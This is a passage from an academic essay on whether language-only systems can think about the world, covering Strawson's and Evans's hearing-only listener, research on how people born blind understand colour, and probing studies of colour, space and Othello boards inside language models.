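A pure thinker seems to have no centre because it perceives nothing, though Chalmers allows an introspective one to think "the entity causing this thought", a description tied to something it is aware of. This rules out the duplicate on the distant planet. But a thought has many causes, such as the power supply, a part of the machine, the people who built it, and usually the previous thought, and the description doesn't specify which one is meant.

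In his second chapter, Strawson asks whether someone whose only sense was hearing would have any idea of particular things that exist when he isn't perceiving them. His student Gareth Evans later named this listener Hero. In Mandik's *Objectivity Without Space*, Hero hears a performance of "Ode to Joy" fade away and later hears the tune again. It could be the same performance, which carried on while he couldn't hear it, or a new one. If Hero can't tell which, he has no use for the idea that the performance carried on.

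Strawson's solution is to add a continuous background tone, the master sound. As its pitch rises, the "Ode" fades and a piece by Bach gets louder. When the pitch falls again, the "Ode" returns. Hero can now treat this pitch somewhat like a place, and say that the "Ode" kept playing at the lower pitch while he was at the higher one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strawson requires only something that plays the role space plays for us, but Mandik takes him to require space itself.

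Evans saw a stronger connection with space. He argued that to think of a thing as existing unperceived, Hero has to think of it as existing *at the same time* as the things he perceives. We get the idea of things existing at the same time from seeing several objects at once, or from holding a small cube in our hands, but a listener hears only one thing after another. Evans also argued in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that a perceiver has to understand what she perceives as due both to how things are and to where she is. When the kettle disappears from view, Anna knows that either somebody moved it or she changed position. If she had no idea of her own position, she couldn't tell these apart, and could hardly think of the kettle as something that was there whether or not she saw it.

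Mandik rejects the arguments that link objectivity to space. He denies that an objective thing must be something one could encounter again, because a flash of lightning exists whether or not anyone sees it, yet nobody can see the same flash twice. He is right about lightning, but the example doesn't show that someone who never encountered anything twice could have the idea of something existing unseen. We understand what it is for a flash to go unseen partly because we know about clouds and hills that we do encounter again.

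His other replies are stronger. Hero doesn't need a master sound that goes up and down like a position on a line. An unordered set of sounds would do, such as those of a washing machine, a saxophone and a crying baby. If Hero hears the same tune with the baby crying both times, he can count it as the same performance. And if he often hears a honk and a ding separately, and then hears both at once, he can think of them as simultaneous without assigning them places.

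If Mandik is right, a perceiver can do without space. That is little help to the pure thinker, which perceives nothing, whereas Hero hears things. The pure thinker never encounters anything outside itself, so it can't ask whether it has encountered the same thing again. Chalmers largely accepts this, since he doubts that it could have singular concepts such as "Obama". That leaves it with the general thought that something causes its thoughts.

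### Is "something causes my thoughts" about a world?

Whether this thought is true depends on what exists. If the pure thinker has the concepts of existence and cause, its thought is about the world in a thin sense. Kant could accept that. He wrote that without sensibility "no object would be given to us", but *Kantian and Neo-Kantian First Principles for Physical and Metaphysical Cognition* (2019) points out that this doesn't imply that the concept of a thing as it is in itself has no significance. Kant distinguished thinking of something from knowing it as an object, and he would probably have counted the pure thinker's idea of an unknown cause as mere thinking.

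McDowell requires that something be able to count for or against a thought about the world. Whether anything can do so for the pure thinker depends on whether that thinker can introspect.

If it can't, then only a contradiction could count against its theories about the world. It could believe in three quantities one day and four the next, and neither belief would be better supported. Purely structural theories are also very easy to satisfy, because almost any large enough collection of things contains relations with the right pattern. McDowell's image of spinning without friction fits this thinker better than it fits Davidson.

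If the pure thinker can introspect, it could discover errors in its theories. Suppose every thousandth thought breaks off halfway, and the thinker concludes that something outside is interrupting it. If the interruptions stopped, it would have a reason to reconsider. But receptivity in Kant's sense includes the mind's being affected by another part of itself, and he called our awareness of our own states "inner sense". In his terms, then, the introspective pure thinker has a sense. Chalmers can use the word "sense" differently, but then his example doesn't count against Kant.

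Even so, this thinker takes in very little. Suppose a dip in the power supply causes each interruption. The dip affects the system, but the resulting state represents only that a thought broke off. So the thinker takes in a fact about its own thinking, and it infers everything it believes about the outside world from such facts.

If people also infer the outside world, from sensations they are aware of first, then the machine's position is much like ours, but with poorer evidence. McDowell denies that people do this. He accepts that physicists infer neutrinos from what happens in a detector, but they can see the detector. I think he and Chalmers really disagree about whether people infer the outside world in this way. The case of the pure thinker doesn't settle the question, because each of them would describe it according to his own view.

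The thinker/talker is better placed to learn about the world because it receives messages from outside. If it receives the message "I am conscious", Chalmers thinks it can know at least that it is receiving those words and perhaps, depending on how testimony works, that someone else is conscious. With enough messages, it could form theories about the world that produces them.

In *How LLMs Might Think* (2026), Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang see a difficulty for actual language models at this step. They hold that the beliefs such a model reasons from would always be about statistical patterns of tokens. If it moved from those beliefs to a conclusion about kettles, it would be confusing words with things. If its conclusions were also about tokens, it might reason correctly, but only about tokens. They were not replying to Chalmers, and he could say that a thinker/talker needn't confuse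 the two. It could infer from the words the best explanation of why someone sent them, which is a good way to reason.

Messages also give it something like Hero's sounds. It can ask whether the person writing now is the one who wrote before. If Mandik is right about the washing machine and the baby, it could answer by using the thread in which a message arrives, without any idea of where the writer is. So there is a fair case that it could think of its correspondents as particular things that continue to exist between messages. Obama and the kettle are harder cases, because it encounters them only in what its correspondents write. Chalmers thinks the chain of speakers is enough for it to think about them. Evans disagreed about people in a similar position. He held that someone who has merely picked up a name can use it to say something about its bearer, but can't think about the bearer without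 knowing which person or thing it is.

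## What people born blind know about colour and sight

Philosophers can only argue about what Chalmers's imaginary thinker/talker could think, but researchers can study people born blind. They learn visual concepts, such as red, shiny or glance, largely from what other people say. They can learn the shapes of many things by touch, but nothing feels or sounds red. Their knowledge of colour is therefore the nearest human case to a system that gets its words from other people.

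John Locke thought this kind of learning must fail. *Aligning sensations* (2026) quotes his story, published in 1690, of a studious blind man who said he finally understood that "scarlet" was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke accepted that a blind person could repeat that marigolds are yellow, but thought he might take yellow to be a texture. In the modern version of this intuition, as Marina Bedny described it to the National Eye Institute (2021), blind people can pick up arbitrary facts about colours but miss any deeper understanding. Her laboratory at Johns Hopkins University ran several of the studies below, and her experiments found nearly the reverse.

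### "Look", "see" and the colour circle

In *Language and Experience* (1985), Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described Kelli, a girl blind from birth. When she was about three, they told her to "look up", and she kept her head still and reached up with her hands. Sighted children wearing blindfolds turned their faces upwards. When Kelli was told she could touch an object but not look at it, she only tapped or stroked it. She explored it properly once they said she could look. So "look", applied to herself, meant exploring with her hands.

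Kelli also knew that other people see with their eyes. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) note in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* that young blind children understand that someone can look without seeing. At four, Kelli knew that physical things have colours, that thoughts don't, and that only eyes can detect colours. She could say that her dog was golden and grass was green. One child can't show what is typical, but Kelli's case shows that a blind person needn't mistake colours for textures.

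Marmor (1978), Shepard and Cooper (1992) and Saysani and colleagues (2018) studied how blind adults think colours are related. In such studies, people judge how similar many pairs of colours are from their names alone. A statistical procedure then places the names on a map, with similar colours close together. Sighted people's maps are roughly circular, running from red through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple back to red, and blind people's maps are broadly similar. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle.

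Sighted people seem to learn some of this from language too. Shepard and Cooper found that colour-blind people came closer to the usual colour circle when they judged colour names than when they judged colours they saw. In *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, the emotions that colour-blind people associated with colour words correlated at 0.82 with those of people with full colour vision.

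However, a circle of colour names can't show which colour is which. If evenly spaced names each moved two places round the circle, the distances between them would stay the same, much as Harnad's dictionary could be about either water or horses. In 2021 Saysani and colleagues found that blind people also place colour words on scales such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe in much the same way as sighted people, and these links help to tell red from green.

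### The facts blind people know less well

Kim and colleagues tested 20 adults born blind and two groups of sighted adults, 20 in the laboratory and 35 online. In one task, participants read the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, and sorted them into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. The first four rows of the table are correlations, where 1 means two sets of piles agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

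| | Shape | Texture | Colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blind group with sighted group | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Average sighted individual with sighted group | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Average blind individual with sighted group | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Average blind individual with blind group | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Agreement in sighted people's labels | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

The last row shows how easily sighted people could put each feature into words. It uses Simpson's index, which is the chance that two labels picked at random are the same word. If eight people label an animal's pile "white" and two label it "cream", the index is (8 × 7 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9), or about 0.64.

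Blind people did worst on colour, which sighted people describe easily, usually in the same word or two. They did much better on shape, which sighted people struggled to describe. This suggests that blind people did not learn about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, because then they should have done best on colour.

To explain this, Kim and colleagues suggest that blind people infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. The mistakes fit this explanation. Half the blind participants said that hippos have fur, a sensible guess about a land mammal, while almost all the sighted participants chose skin. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, 65 per cent of sighted participants picked the parrot, but 63 per cent of blind participants picked the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference can also be more accurate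 than looking. More than half the blind participants said that sharks have scales, as one would expect of a fish, while most sighted participants said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

This method works poorly for colour, because polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. But Locke had another explanation, which Kim and colleagues can't fully rule out. A blind person can connect the word "round" with things she has felt, but "white" is only another word to connect with "polar bear". Facts about colour may therefore be harder for her to remember.

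People may also not mention the colours of things often enough for blind people to learn them from speech. In *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) used film and television subtitles to argue that ordinary speech is a poor source of information about the colours of animals. We have little reason to tell each other that a banana is yellow, and more reason to mention that one is still green.

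Even when blind people know an object's colour, they may make little use of it. In a study by Connolly and colleagues (2007), most blind participants named the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* (2025), they didn't use colour when they sorted the foods into groups.

### The inferences they share with sighted people

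People born blind do much better at reasoning about colour than at naming the colours of particular things. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 people born blind with 19 sighted people. Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, reports that only half the blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for bananas, compared with nearly all the sighted ones. Yet both groups expected two things of the same natural kind, such as two strawberries, to be the same colour. They expected the same of two stop signs, because colour matters to a stop sign's function, but not of two books.

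Participants then imagined finding an unknown civilization on a remote island. Its objects included green gems called Enlys, used for power, and yellow devices called Kanpas, which sprayed chemicals in the home. Participants judged how likely the next object of each type was to be the same colour. Nobody could have seen these objects or heard them described before, but blind and sighted participants both reasoned about them much as they had about real ones. Blind participants had distinguished slightly less sharply than sighted participants between real natural things and ordinary manufactured ones, but this difference disappeared with the imaginary objects.

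The groups also gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do. About a third of each group said that natural things just are the colour they are, and about as many described a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. For things like stop signs, about half the participants in each group appealed to convention and a quarter to visibility. The groups differed somewhat on objects whose colour has no function, with sighted participants appealing to taste in 64 per cent of cases and blind participants in 44 per cent.

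In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. Half of the objects work better with many colours, such as a fairy tale book. The other half included an instruction manual and painkillers. Blind individuals' estimates correlated at 0.59 on average with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted individuals. Separate raters judged how much many colours would help each object do its job, and their ratings predicted both groups' estimates almost equally well, at 0.82 for blind participants and 0.84 for sighted ones. One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are usually for children, and that colours attract a child's attention.

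### How much individuals differ

Averages hide large differences between blind people. In the 2019 study, more than 30 per cent of blind participants gave answers about shape, texture, size and height that were indistinguishable from a sighted person's, but none did so on colour. When sorting animals by colour, blind participants agreed with each other little more than they agreed with sighted people. So some knew colours that others didn't, and each filled in the gaps differently, rather than all sharing the same mistaken picture. Connolly and colleagues likewise found that a few of their blind participants did badly on the colours of fruit and vegetables.

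In 2025 Hauptman and colleagues found that blind people agree much more about how colourful things are likely to be than about which colours they are. Agreement about colourfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.54 among blind participants and 0.57 among sighted ones. People who share an idea of why someone makes a book colourful will reach similar estimates, but knowing that flamingos are pink depends on whether anyone has mentioned it.

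These samples were small, and the blind participants in the 2019 and 2025 studies came from conventions of the National Federation of the Blind in the United States. The 2019 participants averaged more than 15 years of education, so they may know more about colour than other blind people.

Brain imaging also shows similarities and differences between blind and sighted people. *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (Wang et al., 2020) found that a region near the front of the left temporal lobe supports knowledge of objects' colours in both groups, while other regions do so only in the sighted. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (Hauptman, Elli et al., 2025) found that people born blind have brain networks specialized for living things, as sighted people do, although the groups disagreed about which birds resemble each other.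 The shared region for colour knowledge is evidence against the idea that all such knowledge depends on areas trained by vision, though it doesn't prove that blind and sighted people have the same concepts of colour.

The differences between blind and sighted people's knowledge extend beyond colour. In the preregistered study *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025), blind and sighted people listed features of objects and described them with silent gestures. The groups shared much of their knowledge and differed most on animals, for which blind participants listed fewer perceptual features. Few people have the chance to touch an animal such as a giraffe, while everyday objects such as cups are easy to handle.

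### What Mary lacks

Blind participants lack some facts about colour as well as the experience of seeing it, so these studies can't easily separate the two. Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment separates them. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room but knows every physical fact about colour and colour vision. She then leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn what it is like to see red, and concluded that there is more to know than the physical facts, though he later changed his mind. David Lewis replied that she learns no new fact but gains the ability to recognize red at a glance, remember it and imagine it.

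On either account, Mary knew before her release that bananas are yellow, that red is closer to orange than to green, and why stop signs are red. The blind participants who didn't call bananas yellow lacked knowledge Mary already had. The studies mostly test things Mary could have learned in her room, so they provide little evidence about what she gains by leaving it.

Mary is also closer to seeing red than a blind person is. *Temperature, Color and the Brain* points out that she already sees black, white and shades of grey, using the same cones that will let her see red. Unlike a person born blind, she knows from her own experience what it is for a thing to look some way.

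### Whether blind people have the concept red

On one reading of the evidence, people born blind have the concept red. They can think that a shirt is red, infer that it won't match green trousers and ask whether it has faded. On this view, sighted people have the same concept and an additional way of finding out that something is red.

Derek Ball supports this reading with an argument about Mary in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts* (2009). Inside the room, Mary can wonder what it is like to see red, and when she leaves, she can think that she has found out. Her discovery answers her earlier question only if both involve the same concept, so she must have already had that concept in the room.

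The other reading is that a blind person's concept is partial, and that she defers to sighted people for the rest. Chalmers describes Mary this way. Ball's argument doesn't rule this out, because Burge's patient also has the concept of arthritis while partly misunderstanding it. A better argument for the partial reading is that blind people depend on sighted people to tell what is red, but not the reverse. Sighted people can check whether a new thing is red by looking, whereas a blind person has to ask someone or use a device that sighted people designed. If everyone had always been blind, nobody would have had a word for red.

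But deference can't account for everything blind people do with colour words. It helps to explain why "red" refers to red when a blind person says it. It doesn't explain how she knows that the next Enly gem will probably be the same colour as the last, since there was no expert on Enlys to defer to. Gaps in a person's factual knowledge also don't show that she lacks a concept. Someone who doesn't know what colour a hippo is may still fully understand "grey".

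Nearly all the inferences that blind and sighted people share are about colour in general. Someone who mixed up the words "red" and "green" would still expect two strawberries to be the same colour and a fairy tale book to be colourful. So the experiments seem to be good evidence that blind people have the concept of colour, but weaker evidence that they have the concept of red. They seem more likely to have a partial understanding of red, provided that "partial" still means they understand something about it.

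McDowell links being red to looking red. Kelli knew at four that people see colours with their eyes, so she could understand that red things look a certain way to sighted people, but she couldn't know how they looked. Blind people therefore meet McDowell's condition if it requires only knowing that red things look a certain way, but not if it requires knowing what that look is.

### From blind people to machines

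Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, compare a text-trained model to a person born blind. They think text contains words and the relations among them, but the reader's senses have to supply the rest. But the comparison also means we can't conclude that a system has no grasp of colour just because it has never seen any, since the same argument would apply to Kelli.

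Hauptman and colleagues also asked a text-only version of GPT-4, a model from 2023, the same questions. Its estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted individuals, so text carries this kind of information. But similar answers don't show that the model reached them in the same way. When it explained its estimate for instruction manuals, GPT-4 began with "Most I've seen", although it had never seen one. A blind participant reasoned that a manual would need to be a single colour to be easy to find among other booklets. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 had anything like this understanding of why people make things colourful, or relied on a vast memory for text. A blind person often has to work out what a model may have stored, since a large language model trains on between a thousand and a hundred thousand times more language than a 20-year-old has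 encountered, according to Xie and Alanwar.

The main weakness in comparing blind people to a system without senses is that blind people can still touch, hear, smell and move about, and they live among people who can see. The studies show that people can do without sight for many concepts, but not that they can do without every sense.

The other senses help even with colour. Kelli couldn't see green, but she could put her hand on the grass, learn that green is the colour of *this*, and ask someone whether her dress was the same colour. A text-only model has no such contact with grass. Unlike a model, which starts from random numbers, a blind child also has a brain that evolved in animals that could see, which may help her in ways that nobody has yet measured.

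Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing to an illness at 19 months, so she had already seen colours and heard speech. At six, she learned what "water" meant when her teacher, Anne Sullivan, spelled the word into one of her hands while water from a pump ran over the other. Keller later often described colours and sounds in her books, but she learned her first words from Sullivan by touching the things they stood for.

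All this fits the version of McDowell's requirement that applies to a thinker's whole network of concepts. A blind woman's concept of red is connected to her concepts of grass, fire and cloth, which she can use in perception. If every concept needed its own experience, she could have no concept of red, which is hard to believe given what blind people can do with colour.

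## What text-trained models represent about colour, space and game boards

A text-only model has none of the senses that help a blind person learn about colour. But with a model, unlike with Kelli, researchers can record every number in the network while it processes a word, and can change those numbers to see how the output changes. Since about 2021 they have used these methods to test whether a model that learns only from text, or from lists of moves, forms anything like a map of colours, places or a game board.

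### Reading a state and changing it

Each layer of a language model produces a vector *h* for a word. Probing means training a second, much simpler program to predict some property from that vector. To look for latitude, researchers might run the names of a few thousand cities through the model and collect the vectors. They choose weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* comes as close as possible to each city's true latitude, then test the formula on cities they left out. If it predicts those cities' latitudes well, the vectors carry information about latitude.

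A powerful probe may learn the answers itself instead of finding them in the model, so researchers often retrain it on scrambled answers to see how well it does. The model may also contain the information without using it. To check for this, researchers change *h* until the probe gives a different reading, let the network continue from there, and look at the output. If the output changes as it would if the property had changed, the model was using that information.

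This fits what some philosophers require of a representation. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), Harding requires that a state carry information about a property, that the system use this information in some task, and that the state could in principle misrepresent the property. The paper drops the last condition and requires that a representation be useful beyond a single task, as a map of Toronto should help its owner get between any two points in the city, not just from the station to one shopping centre.

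### Colour words and colour space

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) tested BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three text-only models that are tiny by today's standards. The study used 330 coloured chips that 51 English speakers had named. Each chip has a position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space with axes for lightness, red to green and blue to yellow, where the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look.

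They first measured the similarity of each pair among the 18 most common colour words, using both the model's vectors and CIELAB. They compared the two sets of similarities with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if they rank the pairs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. With the words in simple sentences such as "the skirt is red", the best layer of BERT scored 0.24. At that score, the BERT and CIELAB rankings put two randomly chosen pairs in the same order roughly 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The match is weak but real, since it disappeared when they shuffled the colours.

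The second test was a linear probe that predicted a chip's place in CIELAB from the vectors of its names. Its score was the share of the variation it explained, minus the share it explained when the chips' colours were randomly swapped. BERT scored 0.76 and ELECTRA 0.78, but just counting which words occur within one to three words of each colour term gave 0.70 to 0.72. So most of what the probe found was already in the word counts.

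A follow-up, *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (2023), looked at more varied ways people describe colours. The match held for single-word colour names but weakened considerably for subjective or abstract descriptions. Neither result shows whether a model uses its colour map for anything, because a probe alone can't establish that.

### Directions in a rotated world

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a model could connect a whole set of words to a new setting after seeing only a few of them used. They made small text grids of 0s with a single 1, and labelled each with the position of the 1, such as "left" or "northeast". For colours, they paired names with RGB codes, the three numbers that set how much red, green and blue a screen shows. After giving a model examples of some words, such as "north"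 and "east", they tested it on others, such as "south" and "west".

A model might have memorized such pairings, since the web is full of tables of colour codes. So Patel and Pavlick also turned all the directions by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or rotated every colour in the three-dimensional space of RGB codes. Every label was then wrong, but the relations between the words still held. Similarly, someone wrongly told that east is north will take west to be south, because she is relying on how the directions relate to each other. In a third condition, the researchers assigned the words at random, which destroyed the relations too.

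These are the results for GPT-3, the largest model they tested, on words missing from its examples:

| | Original | Rotated | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left, right and similar, first answer correct | 28% | 27% | 13% |
| Compass directions, first answer correct | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours, first answer correct | 23% | 21% | 11% |
| Left, right and similar, one of top three correct | 64% | 65% | 21% |
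| Compass directions, one of top three correct | 60% | 61% | 9% |
| Colours, one of top three correct | 34% | 36% | 13% |

GPT-3 did as well in the rotated worlds as in the real one, so it can't have been relying on memorized pairs. But it wasn't very accurate in either, and the scoring was generous, with "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". The smaller models, which had up to 1.5 billion parameters compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, mostly did little better than choosing direction words at random.

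Later tests of rotation are less encouraging. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) described where objects were by compass direction and asked models for their coordinates, using either the usual axes or swapped, rotated and shuffled ones. Across the paper's tasks, models kept some of their ability under unusual rules but did substantially worse than under the usual ones. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested spatial reasoning in eight languages. On a rotation task, GPT-4o passed 1.9 per cent of the time in English but 26.9 per cent in Korean, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 8.3 per cent in English, and two other recent models passed none. A model that used one good map in every language shouldn't have scores that vary this much. But none of these models was among the strongest of 2026, and the many scores of exactly zero suggest that some models may also have failed to give answers in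 the right form.

### A model that had seen only Othello moves

The clearest evidence that a model uses an internal map comes from the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs all over the board, but a transcript lists only the squares where players moved.

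Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small network of the kind used in language models to predict the next move in millions of transcripts of Othello games. They gave it no rules and no picture of the board. At best, its moves were legal 99.99 per cent of the time. They then retrained it without games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. Its moves were still legal 99.98 per cent of the time when tested on the full range of games. *Representation in large language models* uses this result to argue against the idea that such a model is a giant look-up table, since a look-up table has no entries for games left out of it.

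Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about a fifth of the time. A slightly more complex probe was wrong on only 1.7 per cent of squares at the best layer, compared with about a quarter when they applied the same kind of probe to an untrained network.

The researchers also altered the network's state until the probe read one square differently, for example white instead of black, and checked whether the predicted moves matched the legal moves on the altered board. Measured against that board, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors with the change and 2.68 without it. The method also worked for arrangements of discs that no legal game could produce, so the network can't have been recalling a similar game.

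In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes work very well if they label the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The network represents the board relative to the player who moves next, and Li's linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs by colour. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that a network has no representation of the board.

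Other findings suggest that the network's internal board is less orderly. In 2024, Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and collaborators argued that the network works out the board with many local rules, each covering a few squares, rather than one general procedure. The same year, Keyon Vafa and colleagues studied a network trained on New York taxi routes. It gave valid directions nearly every time, but the street map implied by its answers contained impossible streets, and it did badly when they forced it to take detours. Near-perfect output therefore doesn't show that a network has a coherent map.

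### Places and dates

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) tested whether ordinary language models, the Llama 2 family, represent space and time. They ran the names of tens of thousands of places through the models, along with the names of historical figures, songs, films and books, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude or a date. For places around the world, probes on the largest model explained about 91 per cent of the variation in position. When a whole country was left out of the probe's training, the probe placed that country's cities much less accurately, though still better than chance.

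A model could learn where places are from text because writers tend to mention nearby places together. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) recovered large-scale maps from language using simple associative learning, with no mechanism designed for space. It also found that language accounts for some of the mistakes adults make in their own mental maps. Llama's map could have formed the same way, so it may partly be a map of which places people write about together.

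Most of Gurnee and Tegmark's evidence comes from probing, which is weaker evidence than the Othello interventions. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further by adding causal experiments to its study of spatial relations between objects, such as one being above another. Linear probes recovered these relations almost perfectly from a Llama model, in a part of its vector space organized much like ordinary three-dimensional space. The causal experiments check that the model uses this structure.

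### Smell, touch and movement

Colour, direction and position have a simple structure that is easy to put into words or numbers. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) covered far more of what people associate with words. It compared four models with human ratings of about 4,400 English words.

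The ratings came from two existing collections. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people had rated words on properties that don't name a particular sense, such as how exciting, how large or how easy to imagine a thing is. Xu and colleagues used seven of these properties. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people had rated how much they experience a thing through each of six senses, including awareness of their own body, and through actions with five parts of the body, such as the mouth or the legs. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini nearly the same instructions, four times each. The one change was to ask how much human beings experience something, because the models kept replying that they had no body when asked how much "you" experience it.

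They then tested whether a model agreed with an individual person about as well as two people agree with each other. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no good evidence that the model did worse.

| | Non-sensory (7 scales) | Sensory (6 scales) | Motor (5 scales) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |
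| All four | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

Comparing one scale at a time can miss how the scales combine. Pasta and roses both smell strongly, but pasta is more like noodles once we count taste and appearance. Xu and colleagues therefore also treated each word's ratings as a point in space and compared the distances between words. For the two OpenAI models, agreement with people was only slightly lower on the senses than on the non-sensory scales, and much lower on movement. For the two Google models, agreement was low on both the senses and movement, with no significant difference between the two. The overall decline is well supported, but the three-step pattern, from non-sensory scales to the senses to movement, comes mainly from the OpenAI models.

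GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, whereas GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. If images helped, the newer models should have improved most on the scales most closely tied to vision. In people's ratings, vision has a correlation of 0.69 with ease of imagining and 0.01 with taste. How closely a scale was tied to vision explained 70 per cent of the variation across scales in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26 per cent in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Touch benefited too, perhaps because we can both see and feel an object's shape.

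GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 suggests that training on images helps, but the two models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI has published little about how it trained either. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4, which they take to confirm the general pattern. But DeepSeek-V3 is a text-only model, so this is also a reason to doubt that images explain GPT-4's lead.

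The models had to estimate how people experience things, so low agreement with human ratings of "flower" shows some ignorance about people, but not necessarily a failure to understand "flower". People can answer from their own memories, while a text-only model depends on what others wrote, and people seldom write about which muscles they use. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* mentions work by Wu and colleagues in which further training on some of the Lancaster ratings substantially improved a model's sensory and motor ratings. Some of the gap may therefore come from how models use what they learned from text, rather than from what text leaves out. Still, *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) found a similar weakness when models rated metaphors. Their ratings differed most from people's on how easy the metaphors were to picture, with the biggest errors on the most vivid ones.

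Nobody seems to have repeated the whole study on the models of 2026. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) comes closest. It tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. One of its experiments also used ratings, in this case of 751 nouns on 14 scales. The best model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.89 between groups of people, and larger models did better.

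In two other experiments, the models said whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, although separate groups of people would correlate with each other at above 0.9. Larger models did no better. The models gave more associated words and fewer feelings than people did, and they resembled each other much more than they resembled people. Today's leading models take images as well as text, so a lack of images can't be the whole explanation. Chlapanis and colleagues attribute the gap to training, which rewards predicting words from other words.

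They also searched two small open models for internal features, which are patterns of activity separated out by a second network, and found some that tracked human ratings of sensory, emotional and social content. Turning up the social feature raised the share of social answers by 14.7 percentage points, but turning up the sensory feature raised the share of sensory answers by only 5.3 points. So the models have something that tracks these distinctions, but they don't use it as we do.

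### Why a matching structure isn't enough

Most of these experiments test for a structural match, which is a correspondence between relations among a model's internal states and relations among things in the world. Even if a model's "red", "orange" and "blue" are arranged as the colours are, it doesn't follow that its states are about those colours, as an objection from 1928 shows.

Bertrand Russell argued that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world, not about what has that structure. The mathematician Max Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing, because any set of things can be given the structure of any other set with the same number of members. We pair each member of the first set with one member of the second, then define a new relation that holds between two members of the second set whenever the original relation holds between their partners in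 the first. For example, each of the four main compass points is a quarter turn clockwise from another. Any four kettles have the same structure if we list them and say that each one "follows" the one before it and the first follows the last. So if we know only that the physical world has a certain structure, we know only how many things it contains.

The experiments avoid the simplest version of this objection because the researchers didn't invent a relation to fit. Abdou and colleagues decided in advance to compare closeness between vectors with how alike colours look. But the researchers chose colours, and nothing in the vectors determines that they should be compared with colours rather than something else arranged in the same way.

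Even if we settle that the pattern is about colour, similarity alone doesn't determine which point is red. Blind people's colour circles had the same problem. In a circle of 12 equally spaced hues, numbered 0 to 11, the distance between two hues is the number of steps along the shorter way round, so 0 and 11 are one step apart. We can rearrange the hues in 12 × 2 = 24 ways without changing any distance, because hue 0 can go to any of 12 places, hue 1 must go to one of the two places next to it, and the rest then have only one place each. These are the 12 rotations and 12 reflections of the circle. Two of the 24 put red where red was, two put it where green was, and so on.

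Linear probes have the same limitation. If a model's map of the world were a mirror image of the real one, training would give the probe weights of the opposite sign, and it would score just as well. The researchers' list of coordinates determines which way is east. Similarly, in the rotated worlds, GPT-3's knowledge of how the directions relate fitted a world where north was east as well as it fitted ours, and only the examples in the prompt showed which world was meant. Othello is ambiguous too. The opening position looks the same after a half turn or a reflection in either diagonal, so exactly the same games would be legal if we renamed every square accordingly. Nobody could therefore work out from the transcripts which corner of the board is at the top left.

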